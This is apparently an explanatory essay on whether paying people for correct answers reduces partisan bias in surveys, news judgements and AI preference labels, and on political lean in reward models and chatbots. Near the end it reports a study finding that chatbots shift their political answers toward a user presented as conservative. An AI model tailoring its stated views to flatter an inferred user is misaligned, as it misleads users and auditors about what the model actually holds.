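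Voting intentions in the 2008 experiment are consistent with this view. Giving factual answers that were one standard deviation more Democratic was associated with a 22-point higher probability of intending to vote for Obama among unpaid respondents, but only a 13-point higher probability among paid respondents. Bullock and colleagues conclude that ordinary surveys exaggerate the link between factual beliefs and votes. One could also conclude that the unpaid answers were better evidence of people's loyalties. Graham replies that answers can predict behavior without measuring belief, since a person can act on a claim without believing it.

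Malka and Adelman's argument is more worrying for preference labels than for surveys. A survey question about unemployment covers one fact, so a respondent who reports it correctly has no other way to support his party in that answer. A rater who compares two responses can usually find another reason for the same choice. If he would lose money under the answer key for preferring the response with the wrong unemployment figure, he can still choose the response that favors his party on the next prompt and justify the choice by its tone.

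### Two experiments around Trump's return to office

In two recent experiments, respondents predicted economic statistics, so they could not look up the correct answers. The results were very different, although both experiments recruited Americans through the survey platform Prolific in spring 2025.

In April and May of that year, Graham asked more than 2,500 participants to predict economic growth, unemployment and inflation figures that the government had not yet released. A randomly chosen group could earn $2 for a correct prediction. PsyPost reports that, without payment, Republicans were 0.44 standard deviations more positive about the economy than Democrats. With payment, the gap was 0.38, a 14 percent reduction that was not significant. When Graham counted only whether people expected things to improve, worsen or stay the same, payment made no difference.

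The payment did make people try harder, as they spent longer on the questions and more often left the survey page, apparently to look for information. Graham also asked respondents to write down their thoughts before answering, and the paid group's reasoning was not noticeably more balanced. He concludes that the gap was mostly genuine, though he does not rule out a small effect.

Rholes and Wabitsch surveyed 1,000 people in September 2024 and 1,017 in late March 2025, about half of whom had also taken part in the first survey. Respondents predicted inflation over the next year, read the Federal Reserve's own projections, and then made a second prediction. Some would receive a fixed $4 a year later, while others could earn up to $10 depending on how close their predictions were to the actual rate. In preliminary results, payment for accuracy reduced the difference between the two parties'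 distributions of predictions by about 70 percent, and the predictions also moved closer to those of professional forecasters.

Rholes and Wabitsch attribute most of the partisan gap to misreporting, which they call "cheap talk", though congenial inference could explain part of it.

The different payment rules may explain part of the contrast. In Graham's experiment, a Democrat who lowered her inflation forecast from 6 to 5 percent gained nothing unless 5 was correct. If she had been paid for closeness, every step toward the likely figure could have increased her earnings.

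The inflation question also allowed extreme answers. Without accuracy payments, Democrats' average forecast rose from 1.7 percent before the election to 11.6 percent after Trump took office, while Republicans' average fell from 6.0 percent to minus 2.1. At least some people probably entered extreme numbers, given how far apart the later averages are. Payment also reduced disagreement within each party, so some of the 70 percent may reflect more careful answers in general rather than less partisanship.

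Graham's average of about a third is a better starting estimate for the factual part of a rater's judgement than either the 14 percent or the 70 percent, because it draws heavily on questions with a few fixed options. Like those questions, a preference label doesn't let the rater give an extreme number.

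## Experiments in which people were paid to judge news and other texts

Survey questions about unemployment and inflation mostly test what people remember. A rater instead judges the quality of a text in front of her, which she can often do without knowing the facts. She may find a claim implausible or the tone slanted, and her party loyalty can influence both impressions.

Experiments on judging news are closer to preference labeling. Participants read something another person wrote, often about an event they have never heard of, and judge it quickly. Unlike labelers, though, they usually judge one text at a time, and only whether it is true.

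### Four experiments with news headlines

Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, offered Americans money for telling true political headlines from false ones. Their four experiments had 3,364 participants, all from Prolific. In the first, 462 people saw 16 headlines, half of them true, each shown with a picture and an outlet's name, much as on Facebook. In an earlier test, Democrats had found eight of the 16 more believable than Republicans did, and Republicans had found the other eight more believable. A headline is congenial to a reader if the reader's own party found it more believable than the other party did. One false headline, congenial to Democrats, reported that the White House chef had quit because Trump had eaten only fast food for six months.

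A randomly chosen half of the participants could earn 50 cents for judging at least 13 headlines correctly, or $1 for at least 15. According to the instructions, the correct answers came from non-partisan fact-checkers.

Rathje and colleagues measured partisan bias as the number of congenial headlines a person rated as true minus the number of uncongenial ones. Payment reduced this measure from 1.91 to 1.31, or by 31 percent. Each person saw eight headlines of each kind, so the partisan gap fell from roughly 0.24 to 0.16. The reductions in the other three experiments ranged from 27 to 34 percent, close to the average of about a third in Graham's reanalysis of survey experiments.

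Pooling the four experiments gives 2,092 people who either received the accuracy payment or served as controls:

| Type of headline | Rated as true without payment | Rated as true with payment |
|---|---|---|
| True, uncongenial | 37% | 52% |
| True, congenial | 62% | 67% |
| False, uncongenial | 12% | 16% |
| False, congenial | 32% | 31% |

Payment mainly made people more willing to believe true headlines that favored the other party. In the first experiment, participants accepted 52 percent of these headlines when paid, up from 38 percent. Payment did not significantly change belief in false headlines, and paid participants still accepted almost a third of the false headlines that favored their own party.

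If raters comparing the two responses on unemployment under a Democratic president behaved like these participants, payment would make a Republican more willing to believe response A, which has the correct figures, but no more suspicious of response B, which has the wrong ones. That might be enough to change his label, because the two sets of figures can't both be right, so a rater who comes to believe A should also reject B. The participants judging headlines never had to choose between two conflicting claims.

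Payment may have reduced bias partly by making people more willing to believe the other side in general, including when it was wrong. Belief in false headlines that favored the other side rose from 12 to 16 percent. This rise was not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, but a Bayesian analysis of the same data found strong evidence for it.

Payment improved overall accuracy slightly. In the first experiment, participants judged an average of 10.4 of the 16 headlines correctly without payment and 11.0 with it, compared with the 8 expected from random guessing. The average paid participant needed two more correct answers to earn anything. Across the four experiments, payment also increased the time people spent on each headline from 14.4 seconds to 16.3.

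Payment seemed to improve conservatives' accuracy more than liberals'. Without payment, conservatives judged 9.3 headlines correctly on average and liberals 10.9. Payment raised the conservatives' average to 10.1, halving their gap with unpaid liberals. However, payment helped liberals too, and a company would presumably offer it to everyone. By a rough calculation from the published effect sizes, paying both groups narrowed the gap by only about a fifth.

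The evidence that payment affects the two parties differently is weak, but such a difference would matter to a reward model. In the earlier example, 80 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans chose response A, which gave A a score lead of 0.41. If payment raised the Republican figure to 52 percent and left the Democratic one unchanged, the lead would grow to 0.66. Payment can therefore change how much raters disagree and also which way the chatbot leans, and the change in lean is welcome only if the answer key is right.

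### Rewards for knowing what one's own party likes

The second experiment by Rathje and colleagues, with 998 people, added a group that could earn up to $1 for predicting which headlines members of their own party would like on social media. This group also judged whether each headline was true, but earned nothing for that. Another group could earn money for both tasks.

The effect on accuracy is clearest in truth discernment, the number of true headlines a person rates as true minus the number of false ones they rate as true. It was 2.0 in the control group and 3.0 among people paid only for accuracy. People paid only for predicting their party's tastes scored 1.8, slightly but not significantly below the control group. The group paid for both scored 2.4, which was not significantly above the control group. Adding the prediction task therefore removed more than half of the gain from paying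 for accuracy.

It did so without measurably increasing partisan bias, which was 1.76 in the group paid for predicting their party's tastes and 1.72 in the control group. Perhaps thinking about what friends would like left people with less attention for whether the headlines were true. Money may not have been necessary for this effect, because participants in these groups had to answer a question about their party's reaction before they judged each headline.

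A pay scheme could encourage raters to please their own party even though companies don't ask them to. For example, a rater who earns a bonus for agreeing with other raters, most of whom share her politics, has a reason to think about what people like her would prefer.

Rathje and colleagues also asked how likely people were to share each headline. This question is closer to a preference label than the question about truth, because it has no correct answer and people can weigh accuracy against other things they care about. In the first experiment, paying people for accuracy made them somewhat more inclined to share true headlines over false ones, even though the payment did not depend on sharing. The second and third experiments found no such effect, and the fourth found no overall difference between its groups. In the pooled data, the effect on sharing was 0.10 standard deviations, about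 a third of the 0.29 for truth discernment.

This result is discouraging for a company that hopes to pay raters for checking facts but not for their overall choices. Participants decided whether to share a headline right after judging its accuracy, yet the payment hardly affected their sharing decisions. But people share news for reasons that have little to do with quality, such as making friends laugh. Raters whose guidelines tell them to give weight to accuracy might rely more on their accuracy judgements when making an overall choice.

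### Guessing what the fact-checkers think

As in the survey experiments, some paid participants may have reported what they expected the answer key to say rather than what they believed.

Rathje and colleagues tried to rule this out in their fourth experiment, with 983 people, by motivating one group without money. These participants read that most Americans value accurate news and that spreading false stories damages a person's reputation. They also read nearly the same appeal for accuracy that Prior and colleagues had used in 2008, and learned that they would receive feedback on their score. They accepted 44 percent of the true headlines that didn't suit their politics, compared with 35 percent in the control group and 49 percent in the paid group. If people become fairer to the other side without being paid, guessing for money can't be the whole explanation.

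The test is weaker than it looks, though, because the unpaid group's instructions also explained that fact-checkers had set the correct answers. Unpaid participants who wanted a good score out of pride therefore had a reason to guess the fact-checkers' opinion, just as those who could earn a dollar did.

The group that received an appeal instead of money also improved less on the broader measures. Its partisan bias was 14 percent below the control group's, while the paid group's was 30 percent below, and only the second difference was significant. Money probably worked better than an appeal for headlines, unlike in the much smaller 2008 experiment by Prior and colleagues.

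In the last three experiments, Rathje and colleagues asked the paid participants whether they had ever called an article accurate just to earn more, and promised that the answer would not affect their pay. Only 2.6 percent said yes. If that figure is right, this behavior explains little of the effect of payment, which raised acceptance of true headlines that didn't suit participants' politics by 14 percentage points. Even if everyone who said yes had switched from rejecting all of these headlines to accepting all of them, they would account for 2.6 of those points.

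But people may not like to admit that they answered insincerely for money, and the wording was confusing. The question asked whether they had done this or whether all their answers had reflected their true beliefs, but it offered only "yes" and "no", so "yes" could mean either.

Participants in the second experiment who were not paid for accuracy answered a similar question, and only 4.5 percent admitted calling a headline true because they liked it or false because they didn't. If we take those answers at face value, misreporting was rare, and congenial inference more likely explains most of what payment changed. Malka and Adelman also consider the evidence for knowingly insincere answers on divisive political matters limited and ambiguous. It would be inconsistent to believe people who deny guessing for money but not people who deny cheering for their party.

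Such guessing would harm an AI company most on contested claims. If a rater hides a reasonable doubt because she expects fact-checkers to disagree, the company loses that information and may not notice.

### Claims without a named source

Each headline in the first two experiments came with the name of its outlet, and some outlets have a partisan reputation. Chatbot text often names no source, so the third experiment by Rathje and colleagues is a useful comparison. Its sample of 921 people was matched to the American population. Half of them saw the outlets' names, and half saw the same headlines with the names greyed out.

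Payment reduced partisan bias by about a third in both halves of the experiment. Accuracy, measured as truth discernment, rose from 2.30 to 2.76 when people could see the outlet, but only from 2.00 to 2.15 when they could not. Perhaps paid participants gave more weight to whether a story came from a well-known news agency or an obscure website, and had few other clues when the outlet was hidden. The experiment was too small to establish that the effect on accuracy differed between the two halves. If it does differ, payment might make raters' judgements of unsourced text less partisan without making them much more accurate.

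In *The Role of Source, Headline and Expressive Responding in Political News Evaluation*, Jakesch, Koren and colleagues (2019) showed 400 Americans news claims randomly attributed to the New York Times or Fox News, and used financial incentives to find out whether people were reporting their real beliefs. The outlet had a comparatively weak effect. People's answers depended largely on whether the claim itself fitted their politics, so removing outlets' names would leave most of the bias in place.

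Jakesch and colleagues also found significant evidence of expressive responding, particularly among right-leaning participants. This is consistent with the later experiments, in which payment seemed to affect conservatives more. But 400 people is a small sample for comparing two parties.

### Bias that remains when honesty pays

Economists have designed tasks in which a person's past knowledge should make no difference. In *The Fake News Effect* (2020), Michael Thaler asked people to guess the answers to factual questions on political topics, then showed them a message saying the true answer was higher or lower than their guess. The message came from either a source that always tells the truth or one that never does, and participants estimated how likely it was to have come from the truthful one. According to the instructions in Thaler's companion paper, *Gender Differences in Motivated Reasoning*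 (2020), careful and honest estimates gave participants the best chance of winning a $10 bonus.

Suppose a Republican guesses that unemployment rose by half a percentage point under a Democratic president, and thinks the truth is equally likely to be above or below his guess. He has no reason to trust a message saying the true figure is higher more than one saying it is lower, because his guess already reflects everything he knows. Yet participants consistently put more trust in the messages that favored their party.

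Participants seem to have sincerely trusted congenial messages more, rather than making a political statement at the expense of the bonus. Thaler's evidence comes from people who could revise their guess after the message. They were more likely to revise it toward their own party's side, though messages for and against that side were equally common. Someone who only wanted to make a statement would already have done so in the first guess and would have no reason to move further in the same direction.

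So people still drew some inferences that suited their views when offered a bonus for honesty, even in a task designed to give them no valid reason to do so. The result doesn't show how much bias the bonus removed, but it is a reason to doubt that a larger payment would eliminate the two thirds of partisan bias that remained in the headline experiments.

### Science posts and the use of outside sources

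People can judge a text more accurately by looking up its claims, and a bonus might encourage them to do so. Ronzani, Panizza and colleagues (2024) tested this with 3,999 UK residents in *How different incentives reduce scientific misinformation online*. Each participant saw one Facebook-style post about a scientific claim and rated its validity on a six-point scale. Participants had no time limit and could leave the page to search the internet.

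One group was promised double the participation fee for a correct judgement. A second group read that about seven in ten earlier participants had answered correctly, and a third read that their ratings would help later participants decide. Accuracy was scored from 1 to 6, and random answers would average 3.5. The control group scored 3.87 and the group offered the bonus scored 4.22. Knowing how earlier participants had done raised the score to 4.01. The group told that their ratings would help others scored 3.95, not significantly higher than the control group.

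Only money increased the use of outside sources, such as other websites, and only by 4 percentage points. Of the people who could earn the bonus, 85 percent still reported using none. People who used outside sources scored 0.54 points higher than those who didn't. If the extra 4 percent each gained that much, the group's average would rise by about 0.02 points, while the difference between the paid group and the control group was 0.35 points. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, probably closer attention to the post itself.

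Ronzani and colleagues chose posts that did not divide the public, partly so that participants would not try to guess the researchers' opinions. Their experiment therefore tests accuracy rather than partisan bias. Participants' reluctance to search still matters here, because most raters who sincerely believe a wrong figure apparently wouldn't look it up even for a bonus.

### Requiring research instead of paying for accuracy

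A company could also require raters to search for evidence. Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, compared this with ordinary rating. They recruited American workers on Mechanical Turk to judge 374 news articles, six of which went offline before the study ended. For each article, 18 liberals, 18 moderates and 18 conservatives rated on a seven-point scale how misleading it was.

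The researchers randomly assigned workers to one of three versions of the task. In the first, workers opened the article and rated it without further research. In the second, they first had to search for evidence and submit a link to the best they found. In the third, they reviewed up to four links from the second group instead of searching, including the most popular link among liberals, among moderates and among conservatives. Pay did not depend on accuracy in any version. Workers received 50 cents per article without research and $1 with it, to cover the extra time.

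| Measure | No research | Own search | Evidence found by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between liberal and conservative ratings, all articles | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| The same, political articles from one of the two collections | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Workers needed to match one journalist | 7.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Workers needed to match three journalists | more than 54 | 15.2 | more than 54 |

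Doing research brought liberals and conservatives closer together, especially on political articles that Facebook's software had flagged as worth fact-checking. It made hardly any difference for a second set, drawn from the most popular news articles of the day, where the correlations were 0.83, 0.83 and 0.85.

These correlations measure how similarly the two sides rank the articles, so they can't be converted into a percentage reduction in the partisan gap. If conservatives rated every article one point more misleading than liberals did, the correlation could still be perfect. Agreement on ranking is arguably the more useful measure for preference labels, since only the order of two responses counts.

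Some of the improvement among workers who searched for themselves could be due to selection. Their task was more demanding, and Resnick and colleagues had to assign 2,185 people to it to get 622 who qualified, compared with 1,530 for the version without research. Those who qualified may have been more conscientious. Selection can't easily explain the results for workers who reviewed other people's evidence, because 1,583 people were enough to fill that group.

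Workers from the two parties agreed most when others chose their evidence, but they did not make the best judgements that way. Resnick and colleagues measured quality by comparing the workers' average ratings with those of experienced journalists. About 15 workers who searched for evidence themselves predicted a journalist's rating as well as a panel of three other journalists did. Even 54 workers could not match that panel when they all looked at the same few links, perhaps because a misleading link led many of them to the same mistake. A company that chose between these methods only by the size of the partisan gap would have picked the less accurate one.

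The journalists' ratings agreed more with those of liberal workers than with those of conservative workers. Resnick and colleagues could not determine whether the liberals were more accurate or the journalists shared their bias. An AI company that used journalists' or fact-checkers' ratings as the correct answers would face the same uncertainty, and conservative raters might lose more money than liberal raters for honest disagreement.

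Requiring raters to do research could complement paying them for correct answers, because it can also help raters who are sincerely wrong. But Resnick and colleagues paid a fixed fee for each article, so their results can't show whether a bonus for accuracy would have helped further.

### Partisans who are good at finding errors

Martel, Allen and colleagues, in *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation*, give a reason to be cautious about choosing less partisan raters as an alternative to changing raters' behavior. In late 2022, they showed 2,380 Americans a page of 80 headlines and asked them to flag any that were false or misleading and explain each flag in writing. Sixty of the headlines were political, half of them true, and the other 20 were about entertainment.

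Martel and colleagues scored each participant's political motivation by combining how much they disliked the other party, how extreme their positions on issues were, and how much they knew about politics. The more motivated half flagged 10,259 headlines and the less motivated half 5,305. The more motivated half aimed a larger share of their flags at headlines that favored the other party, but they were also more accurate, with 77 percent of their flags on false headlines, compared with 62 percent for the less motivated half.

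Martel and colleagues found a similar pattern when they looked at dislike of the other party on its own, so knowledge, which is also part of the score, does not seem to fully explain why these people did well. People who disliked their opponents more seem to have tried harder to catch their opponents' errors, many of which were real.

Martel and colleagues then examined Community Notes, the program in which users of Twitter (now X) attach explanations to misleading posts. They had data on 4,025 users from the program's first six months in 2021 and estimated each user's partisanship from the accounts they followed. Professional fact-checkers assessed 461 of the flagged tweets and agreed with 79 percent of the notes on them. About 67 percent of the notes concerned misleading tweets that favored the other side, and 12 percent concerned ones that favored the user's own side. More extreme users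 directed a larger share of their notes at the other side, but the researchers detected no difference in how often the fact-checkers agreed with them.

In both settings, people chose what to flag. A Democrat who reports ten false Republican claims and ignores ten false Democratic ones makes no incorrect reports, but her selection is partisan. A rater can't select this way, because the company assigns the prompt and she has to choose one of the two responses.

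A rater can still be selective about which errors she notices within a pair. Suppose each response contains one false statement, which favors Democrats in response A and Republicans in response B. A Republican rater notices the error in A and chooses B, while a Democrat notices the error in B and chooses A. Both have correctly identified a falsehood, but their labels are opposite. A bonus for spotting a real error in the rejected response would pay both raters, so it wouldn't reduce the partisan gap.

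## Political differences measured in preference labels and reward models

Paying for correct answers removed about a third of the partisan gap in surveys and in judgements of headlines. For preference labels, even the size of the gap is uncertain, because most datasets don't record raters' politics. The few studies with this information found small average differences between the political camps, though differences on particular responses could be larger.

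### How liberals and conservatives rated the same responses

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed measurements in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person read five responses from a language model and rated each one on five qualities, which gave 27,375 ratings. All the prompts touched on gender, and some were hostile, such as one asking why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". The researchers used a model without safety filters and, for some responses, told it to answer as a Republican voter, as a believer in patriarchy, as an empathetic person or with a focus on equality.

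Participants rated one response at a time, on a five-point scale from strongly disagree to strongly agree, so these ratings are not strictly preference labels. Ali and colleagues compared conservatives with liberals of the same country, gender, age group and ethnicity.

| Quality | Definition that participants read, in brief | Conservatives' odds of a higher rating, relative to liberals' | p-value |
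|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Rudeness, disrespect, threats or attacks on groups | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Stereotypical bias | Beliefs about a person's abilities and interests based on gender | 1.04 | 0.67 |
| Helpfulness | Clarity, completeness and relevance | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Emotional awareness | Correctly identifying and considering the user's emotions | 1.27 | 0.01 |
| Sensitivity and openness | Thoughtful, encouraging and open responses | 1.28 | 0.006 |

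The abstract reports as its main result that conservatives rated emotional awareness 27.9 percent higher than liberals did, but the detailed results give that figure for sensitivity and 27.1 percent for emotional awareness. Both figures are differences in odds (the share of people who agree divided by the share who don't), so the shares who agree differ by less than the figures suggest. If 40 percent of liberals agreed that a response was emotionally aware, about 46 percent of similar conservatives would agree. That gap is 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.19 for the average survey question in Graham's reanalysis.

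Even this small gap is uncertain. A standard correction for testing five qualities at once would require a p-value below 0.01, and the p-value for emotional awareness is right at that threshold. Only 208 participants called themselves conservative or rather conservative. The absence of a difference in toxicity ratings is also uncertain, because a rough calculation from the published figures puts conservatives' odds of calling a response toxic between 21 percent lower and 12 percent higher than liberals'. The sample also combines two countries with different party systems, so none of these figures measures a gap between Democrats and Republicans.

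A more serious problem is that the regression estimates one average difference across all the responses. Suppose conservatives were much more likely than liberals to find the "Republican voter" responses helpful, and much less likely to find the equality-focused ones helpful. The two differences would cancel out, giving an odds ratio of 1.00 in the table. Survey researchers avoid this by first identifying which answer favors which party. Until somebody does the same for these responses, the small average differences can't show that partisan bias in the ratings is small.

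Lerner, Dorner and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Preferences?*, came closer to preference labelling by having people compare two texts. They showed 1,000 online workers pairs of social media comments, many of them toxic, that were much the same except for the group they were about, such as Catholics or women. The workers judged whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment and keep the other. The researchers chose pairs that had divided earlier raters.

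Republicans had 1.10 times Democrats' odds of accepting unequal treatment, a difference that was not statistically significant. Independents differed more from Democrats, with 0.81 times their odds. The workers also guessed how the average American would answer. On that question, the odds ratio between Republicans and Democrats was only slightly larger, at 1.13, but it was statistically significant. The second question has a correct answer in principle, because a poll could measure how Americans would answer.

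The analysis may again group opposite choices together. A Republican who would rather delete the comment about Christians and a Democrat who would rather delete the one about Muslims both accept unequal treatment, so the regression counts their answers as the same, even though they would be opposite labels in a preference dataset.

### Which differences could be errors

Paying for correct answers can only help where some of the answers are wrong. In the study by Ali and colleagues, liberals and conservatives did not measurably differ on average on toxicity, stereotyping and helpfulness, the qualities that come closest to having a right answer. A careful reader can check whether a response contains a threat, says that women as a group are bad at something, or leaves half the question unanswered. People will still argue about borderline cases, such as how blunt a sentence can be before it is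 rude.

Liberals and conservatives differed on the two qualities that were hardest to check. The prompts came from collections of test questions, so there was no real user to say whether a response had "correctly" recognised her feelings, as the definition of emotional awareness requires. Whether a response is thoughtful and encouraging depends on taste, and perhaps on how much encouragement one thinks a person who insults women deserves. If a conservative finds a reply considerate and a liberal finds it cold, an answer key can't settle which of them is right.

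None of the five qualities in this study was truth, and the researchers chose prompts on gender rather than on subjects with official statistics. Paying for correct answers would therefore have had little effect on the differences the study found. It could have more effect on labels for political prompts about facts.

### How much a rater's background explains

Some evidence suggests that group differences of this kind hardly matter once researchers account for differences between individuals. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined five datasets in which 2,614 people rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They trained a language model to predict each person's rating of each text. One version received only the text. Others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identification number that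 let the model learn that person's rating habits, or both.

Giving the model a rater's background improved its predictions a little, but giving it the rater's identification number improved them far more, and adding background to the number made no substantial difference. When Orlikowski and colleagues tested the model on raters who were not in its training data, background gave almost no advantage over the text alone. The earlier improvement had come mainly from raters whose unusual combination of characteristics effectively identified them.

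The ratings that Ali and colleagues collected also varied widely among both liberals and conservatives. On a standard measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, liberals scored 0.39 on toxicity and conservatives 0.33. Liberals evidently disagree with one another about most of the things they disagree about with conservatives.

However, Orlikowski and colleagues based their predictions on datasets that did not include politics. They mention a smaller study in which attitudes directly related to the task mattered more than demographic characteristics. For a prompt about a president, party loyalty is such an attitude.

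Raters' backgrounds can affect a reward model even when they are nearly useless for predicting how any one rater will label a response. Suppose 40 percent of liberals and 46 percent of conservatives call a response emotionally aware. The best guess for any one person is "no" in either case, so knowing the person's politics doesn't improve the guess. But a reward model learns from a very large number of labels, so a consistent six-percentage-point difference can change its scores.

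### Models trained on each group's ratings

Ali and colleagues tested this directly by training separate language models on equal numbers of emotional-awareness ratings from liberals and conservatives. Each set had at most 1,040 ratings, because 208 conservatives rated five responses each. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the language model to favor higher-rated responses over lower-rated ones without building a separate reward model. They repeated the comparison with seven small and medium-sized models.

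Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then classified the new responses as emotionally aware or not. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on average, or about five more emotionally aware responses in every hundred. That difference is more than half the 0.083 gain from training on all participants' emotional-awareness ratings, compared with no training. The choice of political group had no significant effect on how toxic the responses were.

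If conservatives had only rated every response more generously, the order of the responses would have stayed the same and training should have produced similar models. The result suggests that the two groups also ranked some responses differently. It doesn't show that liberals gave better ratings. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85 percent of the time on a sample of 50 responses, but the liberal-trained models could score higher only because its criteria for emotional awareness resemble the liberals' criteria.

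Lerner and colleagues also trained models on different groups' answers. A model trained on one group's answers did not usually predict that group better than models trained on other groups' answers did. Some groups, such as people aged 38 and over, were easier to predict whichever data the model was trained on. This doesn't contradict the result from Ali and colleagues, because their models wrote responses instead of predicting human answers. But together the two results are weak evidence that a finished model reliably reflects its raters' politics.

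### Reward models and left-leaning statements

Most research on politics in reward models examines the finished model rather than the raters. In an early example, *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to write 13,855 pairs of statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. *Study*, an MIT News article about the work, gives the example of a left-leaning statement that the law should mandate paid family leave and a right-leaning one that employers should decide.

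Fulay and colleagues scored the statements with three open reward models that other developers had trained on standard preference data. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average, and the lean was stronger in larger models.

Left-leaning raters could have caused this difference, so Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models without any preference labels. They instead used four datasets of true and false statements, covering scientific facts, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and simple everyday knowledge. The statements included the true claim that the British Museum is in London and the false claim that the Danube is the longest river in Africa. They trained three sizes of model on each dataset, and the left-leaning political statements again scored higher in eleven of the twelve combinations.

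The political lean varied by topic. In the reward models trained on preference data, left-leaning statements had their largest advantage on climate change, while right-leaning ones scored slightly higher on taxes. In the models trained on facts, left-leaning statements had their largest advantage on labor unions, and right-leaning ones did best on the death penalty.

Fulay and colleagues considered two explanations for the left lean of the models trained on facts. The first was political material in the datasets. They found it in only about 2 percent of one dataset and less than 1 percent of the others, and removed it before training. The second was that true statements might have resembled left-leaning ones in style, for example by using "not" less often. They tested this with a very simple model that could only count short word sequences. It showed a similar lean on the everyday-knowledge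 dataset, which a language model had written, but not on the other three.

The remaining explanations have been tested less thoroughly. The models may have learned associations between scientific facts and political positions from the large amount of internet text they were trained on earlier. Yoon Kim, an MIT professor who was not involved in the research, told MIT News that language models learn "entangled representations", so training for one purpose can bring out unexpected biases elsewhere. The test statements may also have contributed, because the language model that wrote them may have expressed the left-leaning positions in more agreeable language.

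These results are from 2024, and the largest model had 13 billion parameters, so they are a poor guide to the reward models companies use today. But they show that the partisan gap between raters is a separate problem from the political lean of the model trained on their labels. Even if paying for correct answers led Democrats and Republicans to give identical, accurate labels on every factual question, the reward model could still score left-leaning statements higher, as the models trained only on facts did.

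A left-leaning reward model is weak evidence that its raters were biased, since Fulay and colleagues produced the same lean without any preference labels. If a company used its reward model's lean to judge whether cash incentives for correct answers were working, it could easily abandon incentives that had made its labels more accurate.

### Other ways of measuring a model's politics

Later audits complicate the finding that reward models generally lean left. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) examined seven open reward models, including two of the three that Fulay and colleagues had tested. Elle used 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys instead of pairs of political statements. Each reward model scored every answer to a question. Elle converted the scores into percentages, as if the model were a population answering the survey, and compared them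 with the real answers of 60 groups of Americans.

How closely a model matched people in general depended mostly on the model, but the models tended to match the same groups best and worst. Their rankings of the political parties by closeness of match had an average correlation of 0.83. They came closest to people from the South and people with less formal education. People who named "other" as their party also ranked high, and people with more extreme ideologies ranked low. One would not expect this pattern from models that simply share the views of progressive activists.

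Part of this pattern may come from the method. A reward model that barely distinguishes between the answers produces nearly equal percentages, which resemble the opinions of a divided group more than those of a group that mostly agrees, whatever the model's politics. Elle also instructed the reward models to answer as a member of a particular group, which had very little effect. A company probably can't correct a lean in its reward model just by describing a more balanced rater in the prompt.

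In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) examined the internal activity of Meta's 2024 language model Llama 3.1 8B before and after its training to follow instructions and give responses that people prefer. In earlier work, Tam had used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a pattern in the model's internal activity that distinguished Republican from Democratic text. The new study measured this pattern on 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Medicare for All would".

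Before the training, the model often completed the sentences with partisan text, sometimes from the left and sometimes from the right. For example, it completed the Medicare sentence by calling the plan a disaster. Afterwards it described the proposal neutrally, and on other subjects it typically listed the arguments on both sides. The range of its internal scores also shrank to less than a quarter of its earlier width. But the partisan pattern had not disappeared. When Tam artificially strengthened parts of it, the untrained model wrote partisan text, while the trained model still wrote balanced text. In Tam's earlier work, strengthening the whole pattern did change the trained model's stance.

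Tam argues that the left lean in many other studies may come from tests that force a model to agree or disagree. A model that would normally set out both sides has to pick one, and its choices may happen to count as progressive. The same objection applies to the test by Fulay and colleagues, because both statements in each pair took a side. The test didn't measure whether the reward models would have scored a balanced answer above either statement.

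This is only one model, and Meta trained it on selected example responses as well as preference data, so Tam's comparison can't show which of these made it neutral. But it suggests how a company could get an even-handed chatbot despite partisan raters. If Democrats and Republicans both prefer a balanced answer to one from the other side, their labels may make the model more balanced even though each group likes its own side's answer best.

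The left lean also depends on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which both now have successors. With no information about the user, all six leaned left on three political questionnaires. When the prompt presented the user as a conservative Republican, their answers moved to the right. These shifts were about eight times as large as the shifts to the left, and the models that initially leaned furthest left moved the most. If a chatbot adapts to its user this much, a single test score can't describe its politics and would be hard to trace back to the raters.

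### Labels that people make up on the spot

All these measurements assume that a label records a preference the rater actually had. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is often untrue. They draw on decades of survey research showing that some people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that many others form an opinion only when asked, using whatever comes to mind first.

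Ghafouri and colleagues rely mainly on self-consistency checks, in which the same rater judges the same or nearly the same item twice. They applied these checks to PRISM, where people rated chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were. Both are existing datasets with ratings on a 100-point scale. The researchers used software to find items with very similar meanings and counted a pair as inconsistent if the rater's two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 20 percent of the pairs were inconsistent, compared with 36 percent in PluriHarms.

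Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a rater gave clearly different scores to an identical response. They classed 57 percent as cases where there was nothing to have an opinion about, such as when one rater scored the same greeting, a reply to "Hello", at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classed another 32 percent as cases where the rater's opinion of the response could have changed. For example, another rater gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and a neutral answer can look fair at one moment and evasive at the next. Most of the remaining cases looked like misreadings of the task.

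Inconsistent raters also changed the overall result. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of prompts.

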